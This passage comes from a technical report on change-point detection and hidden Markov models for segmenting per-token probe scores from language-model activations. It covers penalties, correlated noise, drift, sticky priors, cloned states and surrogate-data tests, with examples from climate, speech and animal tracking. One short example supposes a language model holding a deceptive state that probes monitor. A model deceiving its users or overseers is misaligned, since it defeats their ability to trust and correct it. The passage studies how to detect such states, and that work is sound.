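A common choice of $\beta$ comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which on this scale adds $\tfrac12\log n$ for each fitted parameter. A change point adds two parameters, its position and the level of the new segment, so $\beta=\log n$, or 5.99 for 400 tokens. Many papers double both the misfit and the penalty, so *Ms.FPOP* (2023) gives the classical value as $2\log n$.

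As a prior, a penalty of $\beta=\log 400$ makes a segmentation 400 times less probable for each extra change point. This is equivalent to giving each of the 399 possible boundaries independent odds of 1 to 400, so the expected number of change points in the whole answer is about one. For a 4,000-token answer, the BIC penalty rises to $\log 4000$, and the expected number is still about one. The Akaike information criterion, another common choice, sets $\beta=2$ here, which implies a new segment about every 8 tokens on average. Neither figure is based on knowledge of how long a language model's states last.

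The penalty for adding a change point can also vary by position. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) raises it everywhere except near times when the analyst expects a change, such as the usual hours of falling asleep and waking in recordings of body movement. If an analyst used paragraph breaks as the expected change points, the segments would tend to line up with paragraphs, and that alignment would be poor evidence that the language model changes state between them.

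### Finding the best segmentation

A 400-token answer has $2^{399}$ possible segmentations, but an algorithm doesn't need to try them all. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest cost for the first $s$ tokens. The last segment must begin after some earlier token $t$, which gives

$$F(s)=\min_{t<s}\{F(t)+C(y_{(t+1):s})+\beta\}$$

Solving this for each $s$ in turn finds the exact minimum in time proportional to $n^2$. Killick and colleagues' algorithm, PELT, is faster because it discards candidates for the last change point. It drops $t$ once $F(t)$ plus the cost of a segment from $t+1$ to $s$ is at least $F(s)$, because $t$ can then never again be the best choice. When the number of change points grows in proportion to $n$, the running time can be proportional to $n$ too.

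*Binary segmentation* is an older and usually faster method. It finds the best single split, then repeats the search within each resulting segment until no split improves the fit by more than the penalty for adding it. Because it never revisits earlier splits, it can miss the best overall solution. Killick and colleagues found PELT substantially more accurate.

The method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) processes data in order and computes a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last change point. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. In the simplest version, it drops with a fixed probability $1/\lambda$, called the hazard. A hazard of 1/401 gives the same odds as a penalty of $\log 400$, and the self-transition probability in a hidden Markov model plays a similar role. Adams and MacKay tested the method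 on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, with $\lambda=250$, so the expected number of rock changes under the prior was about 16.

Unlike PELT, the online method reports uncertainty about where a boundary lies, but it calculates that uncertainty by assuming that the data within each segment are independent draws from one distribution. Likewise, an exact search is guaranteed to find the best flat segmentation, but that guarantee doesn't help if the signal isn't made of flat segments.

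### How a smooth rise becomes four plateaus

Suppose the average probe score rises in a straight line by three noise standard deviations over 400 tokens. There are no jumps. Cutting the line into $k$ equal pieces leaves a rise of $3\sigma/k$ within each piece. Values spread evenly over a range $r$ have variance $r^2/12$, so the misfit due to the slope is

$$\frac{400}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{(3\sigma/k)^2}{12}=\frac{150}{k^2}$$

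Charging $\log 400$ for each piece gives a total of $150/k^2+k\log 400$. (Charging for pieces instead of boundaries adds the same constant to every total.)

| Flat pieces | Misfit | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.0 | 6.0 | 156.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 12.0 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 24.0 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 35.9 | 40.1 |

The total is lowest for four segments, so the algorithm reports four flat segments of 100 tokens, each 0.75 standard deviations above the last. The totals for three, four and five segments are close, so noise will sometimes lead the algorithm to report three or five instead. It will almost never report a single segment, which is the only result without a false boundary.

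A straight line would fit far better. It has no misfit, and its penalty is 6.0 for a single piece plus 3.0 for the slope, so its total is 9.0, compared with 33.3 for the best staircase. The algorithm doesn't find this solution because it considers only flat segments. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity when they ask whether a neuron's activity ramps up or steps up before a decision.

For a rise of $h$ standard deviations over $n$ tokens, the best number of pieces is close to

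$$k^*=\left(\frac{nh^2}{12\log n}\right)^{1/3}$$

More data or less noise therefore produces more plateaus. The same rise over 4,000 tokens gives seven plateaus, and halving the noise in the 400-token answer gives six. If the plateaus were real, better data would locate their edges more precisely, but their number would eventually stop increasing.

Varying the penalty can also help distinguish real steps from a ramp that the algorithm has cut into pieces. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) describes an efficient way to search a range of penalties. For the ramp, four pieces are best only when the penalty is between 3.4 and 7.3. If the signal really consisted of the four reported steps, four pieces would remain best up to a penalty of about 14.

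### Correlated noise

Change-point models can also find boundaries when the average level never changes. In *first-order autoregressive* noise, or AR(1), each value keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the previous one and adds a fresh random shock:

$$x_t=\phi x_{t-1}+e_t$$

An exponential moving average with $\alpha=0.1$ turns independent scores into exactly this kind of noise, with $\phi=0.9$. If the shocks have variance $\sigma_e^2$, a single value has variance $\sigma_e^2/(1-\phi^2)$. The mean of a long segment of $L$ values has variance close to $\sigma_e^2/(1-\phi)^2$ divided by $L$, and the numerator is the *long-run variance*. The ratio of the two is

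$$\frac{\sigma_e^2/(1-\phi)^2}{\sigma_e^2/(1-\phi^2)}=\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}=\frac{1.9}{0.1}=19$$

Estimating the variance of a long segment's mean from the spread of single scores, as if the scores were independent, gives a value 19 times too small. For a 16-token moving average of independent scores, the estimate is 16 times too small.

Now consider a split in the middle of a 400-token answer whose true level is constant. The BIC penalty allows this split when the means of the two halves differ by more than 3.46 standard errors, calculated for independent noise. If the noise is independent, this happens in about one in 1,900 answers. With $\phi=0.9$, it happens in about 41% of them. Since the algorithm tries every position and keeps the best, it is almost certain to find at least one change point when the noise is this correlated.

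Multiplying the penalty by 19 corrects for this, but a jump in the middle of the answer must then be at least 1.5 standard deviations, up from 0.35, for the improvement in fit to offset the penalty.

### Regime shifts in the North Pacific

Climate scientists argued over this problem in the early 2000s. The Pacific Decadal Oscillation (PDO), an index of sea surface temperature in the North Pacific, can stay high or low for decades. Many researchers interpreted its rapid change in 1976–77 as a *regime shift*, a jump between two stable states.

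Rudnick and Davis (2003), in *Red noise and regime shifts*, tested a procedure that researchers had recently used to identify regime shifts in a collection of climate records. They generated independent random series with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations as the Pacific Decadal Oscillation (PDO). These series were *red noise*, in which slow fluctuations dominate. Their statistics never changed, yet the procedure was likely to find shifts in them. Rudnick and Davis concluded that detecting a shift in this way is not evidence of two stable states. In *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'* (2006), they noted that they had found an uncomfortably high rate of false positives but had not settled whether true regimes exist.

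Rodionov (2006), in *Use of prewhitening in climate regime shift detection*, tested his own detection method for false alarms. He simulated 1,000 series of 100 values at each level of correlation and set the method to give false alarms in 10% of them. With an AR(1) coefficient of 0.8, it gave false alarms in almost 50%. His remedy was to *prewhiten* each series before searching it, by estimating the coefficient and subtracting that fraction of the previous value from each value. Prewhitening also removes much of a real shift. At a coefficient of 0.6, the method detected only 25% of shifts of two standard deviations, compared with 90% when there was no correlation.

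The PDO's shifts in 1948 and 1976 remained significant after this treatment. Rodionov estimated the AR(1) coefficient at 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.66, and the shifts would lose significance only if it were at least 0.8. That is decent evidence that AR(1) noise isn't the whole explanation. However, he estimated the coefficient from 12-year stretches so that shifts wouldn't inflate it, and such an estimate would also miss a slow drift spanning several decades.

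Part of the disagreement was over what "regime" means. Overland, Percival and Mofjeld (2006), in *Regime Shifts and Red Noise in the North Pacific*, distinguish a strict sense, with multiple stable states and rapid transitions, from a looser one, in which the average merely differs for some years. Red noise can produce regimes in the looser sense, and the 104-year record was too short to distinguish red noise from a system that switches between two levels. A segment in a probe trace could likewise be a regime in either sense, and a change-point algorithm establishes at most the looser one.

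*Short Communication* (2020), a response to a new detection algorithm, attributes some of the change points fitted to London house prices to positive correlation rather than shifts in the mean. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of temperatures in central England, recommends allowing for both correlation and mean shifts in one model because they produce similar runs of high or low values.

### Modelling drift, noise and jumps together

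Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, built such a model and added drift as a third possibility. Each observation is a level plus AR(1) noise, $y_t=\mu_t+\epsilon_t$, and the level can move in two ways:

$$\mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\eta_t+\delta_t$$

The drift $\eta_t$ is a small random step at every moment, with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. The jump $\delta_t$ is zero except just after a change point. Large drift steps are improbable under the model and so cost more, in proportion to their square, while a jump of any size costs a fixed penalty $\beta$. With misfit and penalty both on the doubled scale, the algorithm, DeCAFS, reports a change point only where

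$$\frac{(\hat\mu_{t+1}-\hat\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_\eta^2}>\beta$$

A change-point model that includes drift places a boundary only where the level changes too abruptly for drift to explain, whereas the standard model must add a boundary for any change in level.

Romano and colleagues tested DeCAFS on the same kind of well measurements that Adams and MacKay used. A standard method found far too many change points. Raising its penalty to allow for correlation helped, but the method still found too many. With its default settings, DeCAFS gave a much more plausible set of rock layers.

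Correlated noise can make a jump easier to locate if the model allows for the correlation. With $\phi=0.9$, neighbouring values usually differ by about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for independent noise, so a jump of two standard deviations from one token to the next stands out.

In simulations without drift, raising the penalty worked surprisingly well up to a $\phi$ of about 0.5, and DeCAFS was the most accurate method at higher values when the data contained changes. All the methods got worse as the drift grew. The main difficulty is that strong drift around a changing level looks much like strongly correlated noise around a constant one, so the data may not be enough to tell which is present. When Romano and colleagues replaced the random drift with a slow sine wave and included no jumps, DeCAFS fitted the wave as correlated noise in about half of the simulations and produced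 more false change points.

The algorithm might also fail on the 400-token ramp. Romano and colleagues estimated drift by comparing values up to 15 steps apart. The ramp rises by only 0.11 noise standard deviations over 15 tokens, and their estimate measures the spread around the typical difference, which removes a steady slope. The algorithm could then estimate zero drift and fit flat segments again. For steady trends, a model that explicitly includes sloping segments would be safer.

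### Text with planted boundaries

Sometimes there is good reason to expect jumps. *Short Communication* reports that weather stations in the United States move or have their gauges changed about six times a century on average. Text that switches between a human author and a language model is another example, and researchers can choose where the boundaries go.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, took 100 human-written documents from each of three collections and had language models rewrite part of each, with a single boundary between human and machine text at a random position. A detector then scored every sentence for signs of machine authorship. One baseline labelled each sentence separately, and another took a majority vote among neighbouring sentences. The change-point methods compared average scores on either side of each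 possible boundary. A weighted version counted sentences with more reliable scores, usually the longer ones, more heavily.

The table gives a standard measure of boundary error, for which lower is better.

| Method | WikiQA | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Majority vote | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Change points | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Weighted change points | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

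The change-point methods did better than voting on two collections and tied on the third. But on News and Story, where there was only one true boundary, they reported an average of 1.0 to 2.6 too many. Voting was closer on News, with 0.3 too many. So even on texts built to match the prior, the boundary count is less reliable than the overall error suggests. The extra boundaries could come from uneven scores within one author's text, since the method assumes that only a change of author shifts the average.

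Li and colleagues' mathematical guarantees also assume that each segment has a single author, human or machine, but people often edit a model's sentences. On a dataset of real collaborations that gives jointly written sentences a third label, the change-point methods again had the lowest boundary error, but a model trained on that dataset came closest to the right number of boundaries.

### Change points in training

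No one inserts known change points into a model's training, so the dates a method finds can't be checked against correct ones. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* followed a small language model through 30,800 training steps. At saved checkpoints, the researchers compared how predictable grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentences were to the model, in 67 categories of grammar. They then used two methods to estimate when the gap between the versions shifted. One, a form of CUSUM, picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the average gap before and after it. The other comes from ruptures, a software library for change-point detection.

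| Pattern of learning | Average date, CUSUM | Average date, ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from early on | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Correct only later | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong from early on | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For the categories that the model learned late, the average dates from CUSUM and ruptures differ by more than 13,000 steps. The methods also disagree on single categories. For one type of question, CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives step 9,750. The study reports the CUSUM dates as its main result, partly because they separate the groups more clearly. That is a weak reason, since a method can separate groups clearly and still date the changes wrongly.

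This form of CUSUM has a particular problem with drift. If the gap grows linearly across checkpoints, the average after a cut exceeds the average before it by half the total rise, wherever the cut falls. Every date therefore fits equally well, and noise determines which one the method picks. Noise has the most influence near the ends, where one of the two averages covers only a few checkpoints, and many of the CUSUM dates do lie there, at step 350 or at 28,000 and later. The usual version of the statistic, which Li and colleagues start from, corrects for this by giving less weight to cuts that leave few observations on one side.

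The ruptures dates take only five values across all the categories, from step 3,450 to step 9,750, as they would if the search considered only every few checkpoints. Their averages fall close to the study's proposed critical phase of learning, between steps 5,000 and 7,000, but a search limited to a few early dates would put the averages there whether or not such a phase exists.

The model may still have gone through an abrupt change. One test would be to fit a smooth learning curve to each gap and check whether adding a jump improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Saving more checkpoints around the proposed date would also help, because a real jump would stay steep at the finer spacing, while a gradual rise would spread over the new checkpoints.

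## How a hidden Markov model trades evidence against switching

A change-point model gives every segment its own level, so it can't show that the third block of an answer returns to the state in the first. A hidden Markov model can, because it fits the whole series with a small set of recurring states. It also replaces the fixed penalty for each boundary with a switching probability that can be estimated from the data.

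### The model and its algorithms

The model has three parts. An initial distribution gives the probability of each state at the first token. A transition matrix $A$ contains the probability $A_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ at the next token, and its diagonal entries are the self-transition probabilities. An observation model gives the density $g_j(y)$ of a score $y$ in state $j$, often a Gaussian with its own mean and variance. If $z_t$ is the state at token $t$ and $y_t$ is the score, the joint probability of a path of states and the scores is

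$$P(z_1)\,g_{z_1}(y_1)\prod_{t=2}^{n}A_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,g_{z_t}(y_t)$$

This formula assumes that the scores are independent of each other given the states, so any correlation between scores has to come from the states.

With two states, a 400-token answer has $2^{400}$ possible paths. The *forward–backward algorithm* sums over all of them in two passes. The forward pass computes $f_t(j)$, the joint probability of the scores up to token $t$ and of state $j$ at that token. The backward pass computes $b_t(i)$, the probability of all later scores if the state at token $t$ is $i$:

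$$f_t(j)=g_j(y_t)\sum_i f_{t-1}(i)A_{ij},\qquad b_t(i)=\sum_j A_{ij}\,g_j(y_{t+1})\,b_{t+1}(j)$$

The posterior probability of state $j$ at token $t$, given the whole answer, is $f_t(j)\,b_t(j)$ divided by the sum of this product over all states. The forward values at the last token sum to the likelihood of the series.

The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the most likely path. It replaces the sum in the forward pass with a maximum, records which previous state gave that maximum, and traces the choices back from the best final state. Plots that divide a recording into coloured segments usually show this path.

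Analysts rarely know the parameters in advance, so they estimate them with *expectation–maximisation*, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first step runs the forward–backward algorithm to get the expected number of tokens in each state and the expected number of transitions of each kind. The second step sets each state's mean to the average score, weighted by each token's posterior probability of being in that state, and sets $A_{ij}$ to the expected share of transitions from $i$ that go to $j$. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. If the initial self-transition probabilities are very high, the model smooths away brief visits, so the next round counts few switches and the estimated probabilities can stay high. Analysts therefore try many starting points.

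### The cost of a brief visit

Consider two states, low and high, that both have self-transition probability $p$. Suppose an answer is in the low state before and after a stretch of $d$ tokens. One path stays low throughout, and another is high for exactly those $d$ tokens. Both make $d+1$ transitions between the last token before the stretch and the first token after it. The path that stays low has prior probability $p^{d+1}$ over these transitions. The other path switches twice and stays high $d-1$ times, so its prior probability is $(1-p)^2p^{d-1}$. The log of the ratio is

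$$\log\frac{p^{d+1}}{(1-p)^2\,p^{d-1}}=2\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The scores must supply this much evidence before the visit appears in the most likely path. The evidence is measured in *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The length $d$ cancels, so a long visit needs no more total evidence than a short one.

If the scores have means of −0.5 and 0.5 and unit variance, the evidence from one token is

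$$\log\frac{g_{\text{high}}(y)}{g_{\text{low}}(y)}=\frac{(y+0.5)^2-(y-0.5)^2}{2}=y$$

During a real visit, each token's score averages 0.5 nats. With $p=0.98$, the odds of staying are 49 to 1, so switching in and out carries a penalty of $2\log 49=7.8$ nats, which takes about 16 tokens to offset. The path tends to omit shorter visits. With $p=0.9$, the penalty is $2\log 9=4.4$ nats, or about 9 tokens.

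| Self-transition probability | Expected time in a state (tokens) | Cost of a visit (nats) | Tokens needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.4 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 0.998 | 500 | 12.4 | 25 |

The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so raising the expected time in a state from 10 to 500 tokens doesn't even triple it. The distance between the states matters more. For means separated by $\delta$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, each token supplies $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats on average, and the number of tokens needed is

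$$d^*=\frac{4\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the earlier blocks with levels of 0.4 and 0.6 and a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold at $p=0.98$ is 35 tokens.

These thresholds are averages. When the means are one standard deviation apart, the evidence from $d$ tokens has a standard deviation of $\sqrt d$ nats. At $p=0.98$, an 8-token visit supplies the required 7.8 nats about 9% of the time, and a 30-token visit about 91%. The true detection rates are somewhat higher, because the algorithm can move the boundaries to include or exclude particular tokens.

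The switching penalty protects well against noise that is independent from token to token. If the answer stays in the low state throughout, the evidence accumulated from any given token onward has at most a 1 in $49^2$, or 1 in 2,401, chance of ever reaching the required 7.8 nats. Noise therefore creates a false visit in the middle of a 400-token answer at most 17% of the time. These limits don't hold for correlated noise, and when the correlation is as strong as in the earlier autoregressive example, chance fluctuations can easily reach 7.8 nats.

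A visit at the start or end of an answer has only one boundary, so it incurs half the switching penalty of a visit with two. A monitor that runs only the forward pass while the language model is still writing also applies the penalty for just one boundary. It can report a visit after about eight tokens, but a later analysis of the full answer may remove that visit.

The most likely path also leaves out visits that fall just short of the evidence needed to include them. A 12-token visit with average evidence supplies 6 nats, which is too little for it to appear in the path, but the odds against it are only about 6 to 1. One could plot the posterior probabilities to show this uncertainty, or keep several candidate segmentations. In the speech recordings described earlier, Fox and colleagues had an error rate of 19.37% when they took the most likely candidate for each meeting, and 14.61% when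 they used the true labels to choose the best of the top five.

Stickiness has much less effect when the model uses many coordinates of an activation at once. If 100 coordinates had independent noise and the states' means were one standard deviation apart in each, a single token would supply 50 nats of evidence on average, enough to outweigh the penalty for switching to another state and back even at $p=0.998$. The segments would then depend almost entirely on the observation model. Real coordinates are correlated, so a model that treats them as independent counts the same evidence several times.

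### How long the model expects states to last

A constant probability of leaving a state implies a *geometric* distribution of durations. The probability that a visit lasts exactly $d$ tokens is

$$P(d)=p^{d-1}(1-p)$$

If a state has probability $p$ of continuing at each token, a visit to it lasts $1/(1-p)$ tokens on average, but the most probable duration is always one token. At $p=0.98$ the mean is 50 tokens, and 26% of visits last 15 tokens or fewer. The most likely path tends to omit these short visits, so its segments are too long on average even when every parameter is correct. The expected number of switches computed by the forward–backward algorithm doesn't have this bias when the model is right.

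Many real durations aren't geometric. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of beaked whales, whose foraging time at the bottom of a deep dive follows a very different distribution. A state that lasted for a sentence would also fit poorly, because a geometric distribution makes one token the most likely length and few sentences are that short.

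A *hidden semi-Markov model* gives each state an explicit distribution of durations, such as a Poisson. When the model enters a state, it draws a duration, stays for that many steps and then moves to another state. *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2012) combines this with an unlimited number of possible states and lets the analyst include prior knowledge about durations. However, a prior that favours 20-token visits tends to produce segments of about that length wherever the scores are ambiguous.

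The extra flexibility of a semi-Markov model also takes more computation. For $T$ observations and $K$ states, computation grows as $TK^2$ in an ordinary hidden Markov model and as $T^2K+TK^2$ in a semi-Markov one (Zhou, Gao and Paninski, 2020, *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model*). For 400 tokens and four states, the second expression is about 100 times the first.

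### What the stickiness parameter adds

The number of states is usually unknown too. The *hierarchical Dirichlet process hidden Markov model*, or HDP-HMM, infers it from the data without setting an upper limit. Its prior gives each state $k$ a weight $q_k$ that all rows of the transition matrix share, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how closely each row follows these weights. On average, $A_{jk}$ equals $q_k$ for every current state $j$, so the prior makes staying in a state no more probable than entering it from any other state.

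This is why the non-sticky version splits states. Fox and colleagues simulated five persistent states that emitted symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The non-sticky model could explain the data by giving different symbols their own states and switching rapidly among them. Once the fitting algorithm has found such an alternation, the transition counts make it more probable, so the pattern reinforces itself. The sticky version adds an amount $\kappa$ to the prior weight for staying:

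$$E[A_{jj}]=\frac{\alpha q_j+\kappa}{\alpha+\kappa}$$

Observed transitions then compete with this prior. If a given sequence of states contains $n_j$ transitions out of state $j$, counting those that stay, and $n_{jj}$ of them stay, the estimate becomes

$$E[A_{jj}\mid \text{transitions}]=\frac{\alpha q_j+\kappa+n_{jj}}{\alpha+\kappa+n_j}$$

*Large-Scale Characterization and Segmentation of Internet Path Delays with Infinite HMMs* (2019) uses the same counts in its sampling formula. There, $\kappa$ acts as a number of imaginary transitions in which the state stayed the same.

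Suppose $\alpha=2$, $\kappa=98$ and $q_j$ is close to zero, so the prior expects a self-transition probability of 0.98. If the state actually persists only half the time, the estimate is 0.94 after 10 transitions, 0.74 after 100, 0.54 after 1,000 and 0.505 after 10,000. The same $\kappa$ can therefore dominate the analysis of one 400-token answer and have no visible effect on a large collection of answers. This makes $\kappa$ hard to interpret without knowing the number of transitions, and researchers who segment mouse behaviour tune it to their data.

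The prior that Fox and colleagues used for speech shows how weak a sticky prior can be. On average, about 99% of its weight favored staying with the same speaker, but the total weight, $\alpha+\kappa$, had a mean of only 6, so a few dozen observed transitions would outweigh it. The prior probably helped mainly when the algorithm was evaluating a new state with few transitions of its own. The researchers also built in persistence by averaging the sound features over quarter-second blocks and requiring each turn to last at least half a second.

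A sticky prior doesn't have to produce slow states. In another simulation, each state had a self-transition probability of 0.4. The sticky model inferred a low $\kappa$ and recovered the states as quickly as the non-sticky model, though with more variable results. This is good evidence that the model can learn fast switching when $\kappa$ isn't fixed. But a hidden Markov model generated the data, so the test doesn't show what happens when the scores drift or have correlated noise.

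Zhou and colleagues identify another limitation of the sticky model. The ratio $\kappa/(\alpha+\kappa)$ sets the average persistence, but $\alpha+\kappa$ controls how similar the states are in both their durations and their transitions to other states. Suppose some people at a meeting talk at length and others are brief, but anyone may speak next. Matching the varied durations requires a small $\alpha+\kappa$, while matching the similar transitions requires a large one. Zhou and colleagues add one parameter so that the two can be controlled separately, and their model recovered simulated states of this kind more accurately. Some apparent failures of the Markov assumption may therefore come from an inflexible prior, and changing the prior is easier than moving to a semi-Markov model.

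### Why a poor fit produces extra states

Stickiness can't correct a wrong observation model. Suppose a language model stays in a deceptive state while the probe scores are high on verbs and low on commas. A single Gaussian fits these scores badly. Using separate hidden states for verbs and commas fits them better, but the analysis then shows rapid switching even though the deceptive state never ended.

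Pohle and colleagues show that if one state's scores come from a mixture of two distributions, splitting that state in two, with a suitable transition matrix, gives a model with exactly the same probabilities. If the original state has a self-transition probability of 0.98 and the two kinds of score are equally common, each new state has a self-transition probability of only 0.49.

To find out how often such problems add states, Pohle and colleagues simulated data with two true states and several kinds of extra structure. For each kind, they generated 100 series of 5,000 observations and fitted standard models, which ignore the extra structure, with two to five states. The table shows how often the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and BIC selected more than two states.

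| Structure that the fitted model ignored | AIC chose too many | BIC chose too many |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers in 0.5% of observations | 100% | 70% |
| Heavy-tailed scores in one state | 100% | 100% |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | 100% | 86% |
| Differences between individuals | 97% | 21% |
| Non-geometric durations | 100% | 100% |
| Transitions that depend on the previous two states | 100% | 98% |
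| Correlated fluctuations within each state | 100% | 95% |
| None (the model was correct) | 63% | 0% |

BIC worked perfectly when the model was correct and poorly under most of the violations. Language-model activations could easily violate the model in several of these ways at once. Scores might depend on position in the answer, differ between prompts and fluctuate slowly within a state.

Pohle and colleagues found the same thing with real data when they fitted models to 25,103 hourly positions of a muskox in Greenland. Biological knowledge suggested three or four behaviours, but both criteria kept improving up to nine states, the largest number they tried. In the five-state model, two states involved almost no movement, with average steps of 3.4 and 10.8 metres. The collar's location error was about 10 metres, so measurement error could have produced the difference between these two states.

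Using a different criterion to select the number of states can help. The integrated completed likelihood, which favours clearly separated states, selected two states in most of Pohle and colleagues' simulations, but it can merge real states whose observations overlap. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) tested a penalised method called DPMLE on simulated data with three true states and some outliers. In all 100 trials, AIC and BIC selected four states and DPMLE selected three. This doesn't show that DPMLE would work as well with correlated noise or non-geometric durations.

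Improving the observation model addresses the problem more directly. When Fox and colleagues modeled each speaker's sound with a single Gaussian, the error rate was 34.97% with the persistence prior and 36.89% without it. Mixtures of Gaussians produced the lower rates given earlier, 17.84% with the prior and 23.91% without it. The better observation model therefore reduced the error more than the prior did, and the prior helped more once the observation model was flexible.

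*Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2010) handles correlation within a state by giving each state its own linear rules for how the data evolve. On three simulated datasets, models that learned these rules recovered the states much better than a sticky hidden Markov model applied to the step-to-step changes. These models also use $\kappa$, which *Bayesian Nonparametric Dynamical Clustering of Time Series* (2025) describes as preventing unrealistically fast transitions. For a language model, however, nobody knows in advance which transition speeds are realistic.

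### Cloned states

Extra states can be copies of one another. Suppose the correct model has one low and one high state, each with a self-transition probability of 0.98. A three-state model can replace the high state with two copies that have identical score distributions. The low state moves to each copy with probability 0.01, and each copy returns to the low state with probability 0.02. Each copy's remaining 0.98 can be split between staying in that copy and moving to the other.

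| Version | Stay in the same high state | Move to the other copy | Mean visit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high state | 0.98 | – | 50 |
| Two copies that alternate | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Two copies that never alternate | 0.98 | 0 | 50 |

All three versions give the same likelihood for every series of scores, because the two copies emit the same scores and have the same chance of returning to the low state. With alternating copies, however, a path drawn from the posterior would divide a 100-token stretch of high scores into about 50 segments. The average self-transition probability across the model's states would also fall from 0.98 to 0.65, even though the system had not changed.

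Copies that never alternate within an episode cause a different error. The measured durations are correct, but a return to the high state gets a different label half the time, so an analyst would see two kinds of high episode where there is only one. Stickiness favours this error over rapid alternation. One of Fox and colleagues' fitting algorithms gave several labels to separate occurrences of the same state, and merging those labels would have left the likelihood essentially unchanged.

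A perfect clone would worsen the BIC score, because it adds parameters without improving the fit. Clones are more likely when the analyst fixes too many states in advance, or when a copy compensates for another error in the model. In Pohle and colleagues' test with non-geometric durations, the two true states had means of 0.5 and 4. The three-state fits had average means of 0.541, 0.465 and 3.997, so two of the states were near copies. The three-state model still had the better BIC score in every run, because the extra state could approximate durations that the two-state model couldn't represent.

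Before interpreting a state's duration, an analyst should therefore merge states whose score distributions are nearly identical and recalculate the duration. In the example above, merging the alternating copies restores the self-transition probability of 0.98 (0.49 + 0.49). When the distributions differ slightly, as 0.541 and 0.465 do, the decision is less clear, and it is safer to report the durations with and without the merge.

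## Tests that tell structure in the data from structure in the prior

Merging duplicate states corrects the estimate of how long a state lasts, but a hidden Markov model also finds states in scores that merely drift. A common check is to run the same analysis on artificial data without segments and see whether the output changes.

### Surrogate data

*Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) describes how to test a series against surrogate data. The analyst chooses a *null hypothesis*, which is a simple possible explanation for the data, and a statistic, such as the number of segments. She then generates surrogate series that fit the null hypothesis and share chosen properties with the real series, and computes the statistic for every series. If the real value is higher than those of all 19 surrogates, the null hypothesis would produce that result only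 one time in 20. A test that also counts unusually low values needs 39 surrogates. *Surrogate time series* recommends ranking the values like this instead of counting standard deviations, because many statistics don't follow a bell curve.

The simplest surrogate contains the same scores in random order. Shuffling destroys every relationship between tokens, so a series that differs from its shuffled copies has some correlation over time. The series could still be drift or correlated noise.

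Shuffling has to come before smoothing. A 16-token mean of noise has about 45 episodes in 400 tokens. Shuffling the raw scores and then smoothing them also gives about 45, so the test correctly detects no persistence. Shuffling the smoothed scores gives about 200, which would make the noise seem to have persistent states.

Autoregressive surrogates keep some of the correlation. In the simplest version, the analyst estimates the mean $m$, the variance $v$ and the autocorrelation $a$ at a distance of one token, and generates

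$$x_t=m(1-a)+a\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{v(1-a^2)}\;e_t$$

where each $e_t$ is an independent Gaussian draw with unit variance. Adding earlier values to the formula preserves the autocorrelation at longer distances.

Phase randomisation preserves a series' autocorrelation at every distance. A Fourier transform rewrites the series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is the wave's starting point. The analyst replaces the phases with random ones and adds the waves up again. The autocorrelation depends only on the amplitudes, which don't change. Sharp edges disappear because they require many waves to line up at one moment, which random phases prevent.

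These surrogates are necessary because discrete states and smooth noise can have the same autocorrelation. A series that switches between two levels, staying at its current level with probability $p$ at each token, has autocorrelation $(2p-1)^k$ at a distance of $k$ tokens. For $p=0.98$ this is $0.96^k$, which is also the autocorrelation of first-order autoregressive noise with $\phi=0.96$. But runs last 50 tokens on average in the switching series and 11 in the autoregressive one.

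Noise can hide this difference. Suppose the levels are −0.5 and 0.5 and each token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Mean run lengths fall to 2.33 tokens for the switching series and 2.28 for a continuous series with the same autocorrelation, and it would take over 10,000 tokens to distinguish them reliably by mean run length. Averaging helps because 16-token means within a block have a noise standard deviation of 0.25, so they cluster around two levels four standard deviations apart. A moving average also lengthens runs, but it can't create those two clusters from Gaussian noise, because averages of Gaussian noise are still Gaussian.

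A probe's output scale can create clean segments. Many probes convert a logit into a probability, which flattens high and low values. If the logit rises steadily from −10 to 10 over 400 tokens, the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9 for about 312 of them, so its plot looks like two plateaus with a transition between them. Testing logits is therefore safer than testing probabilities.

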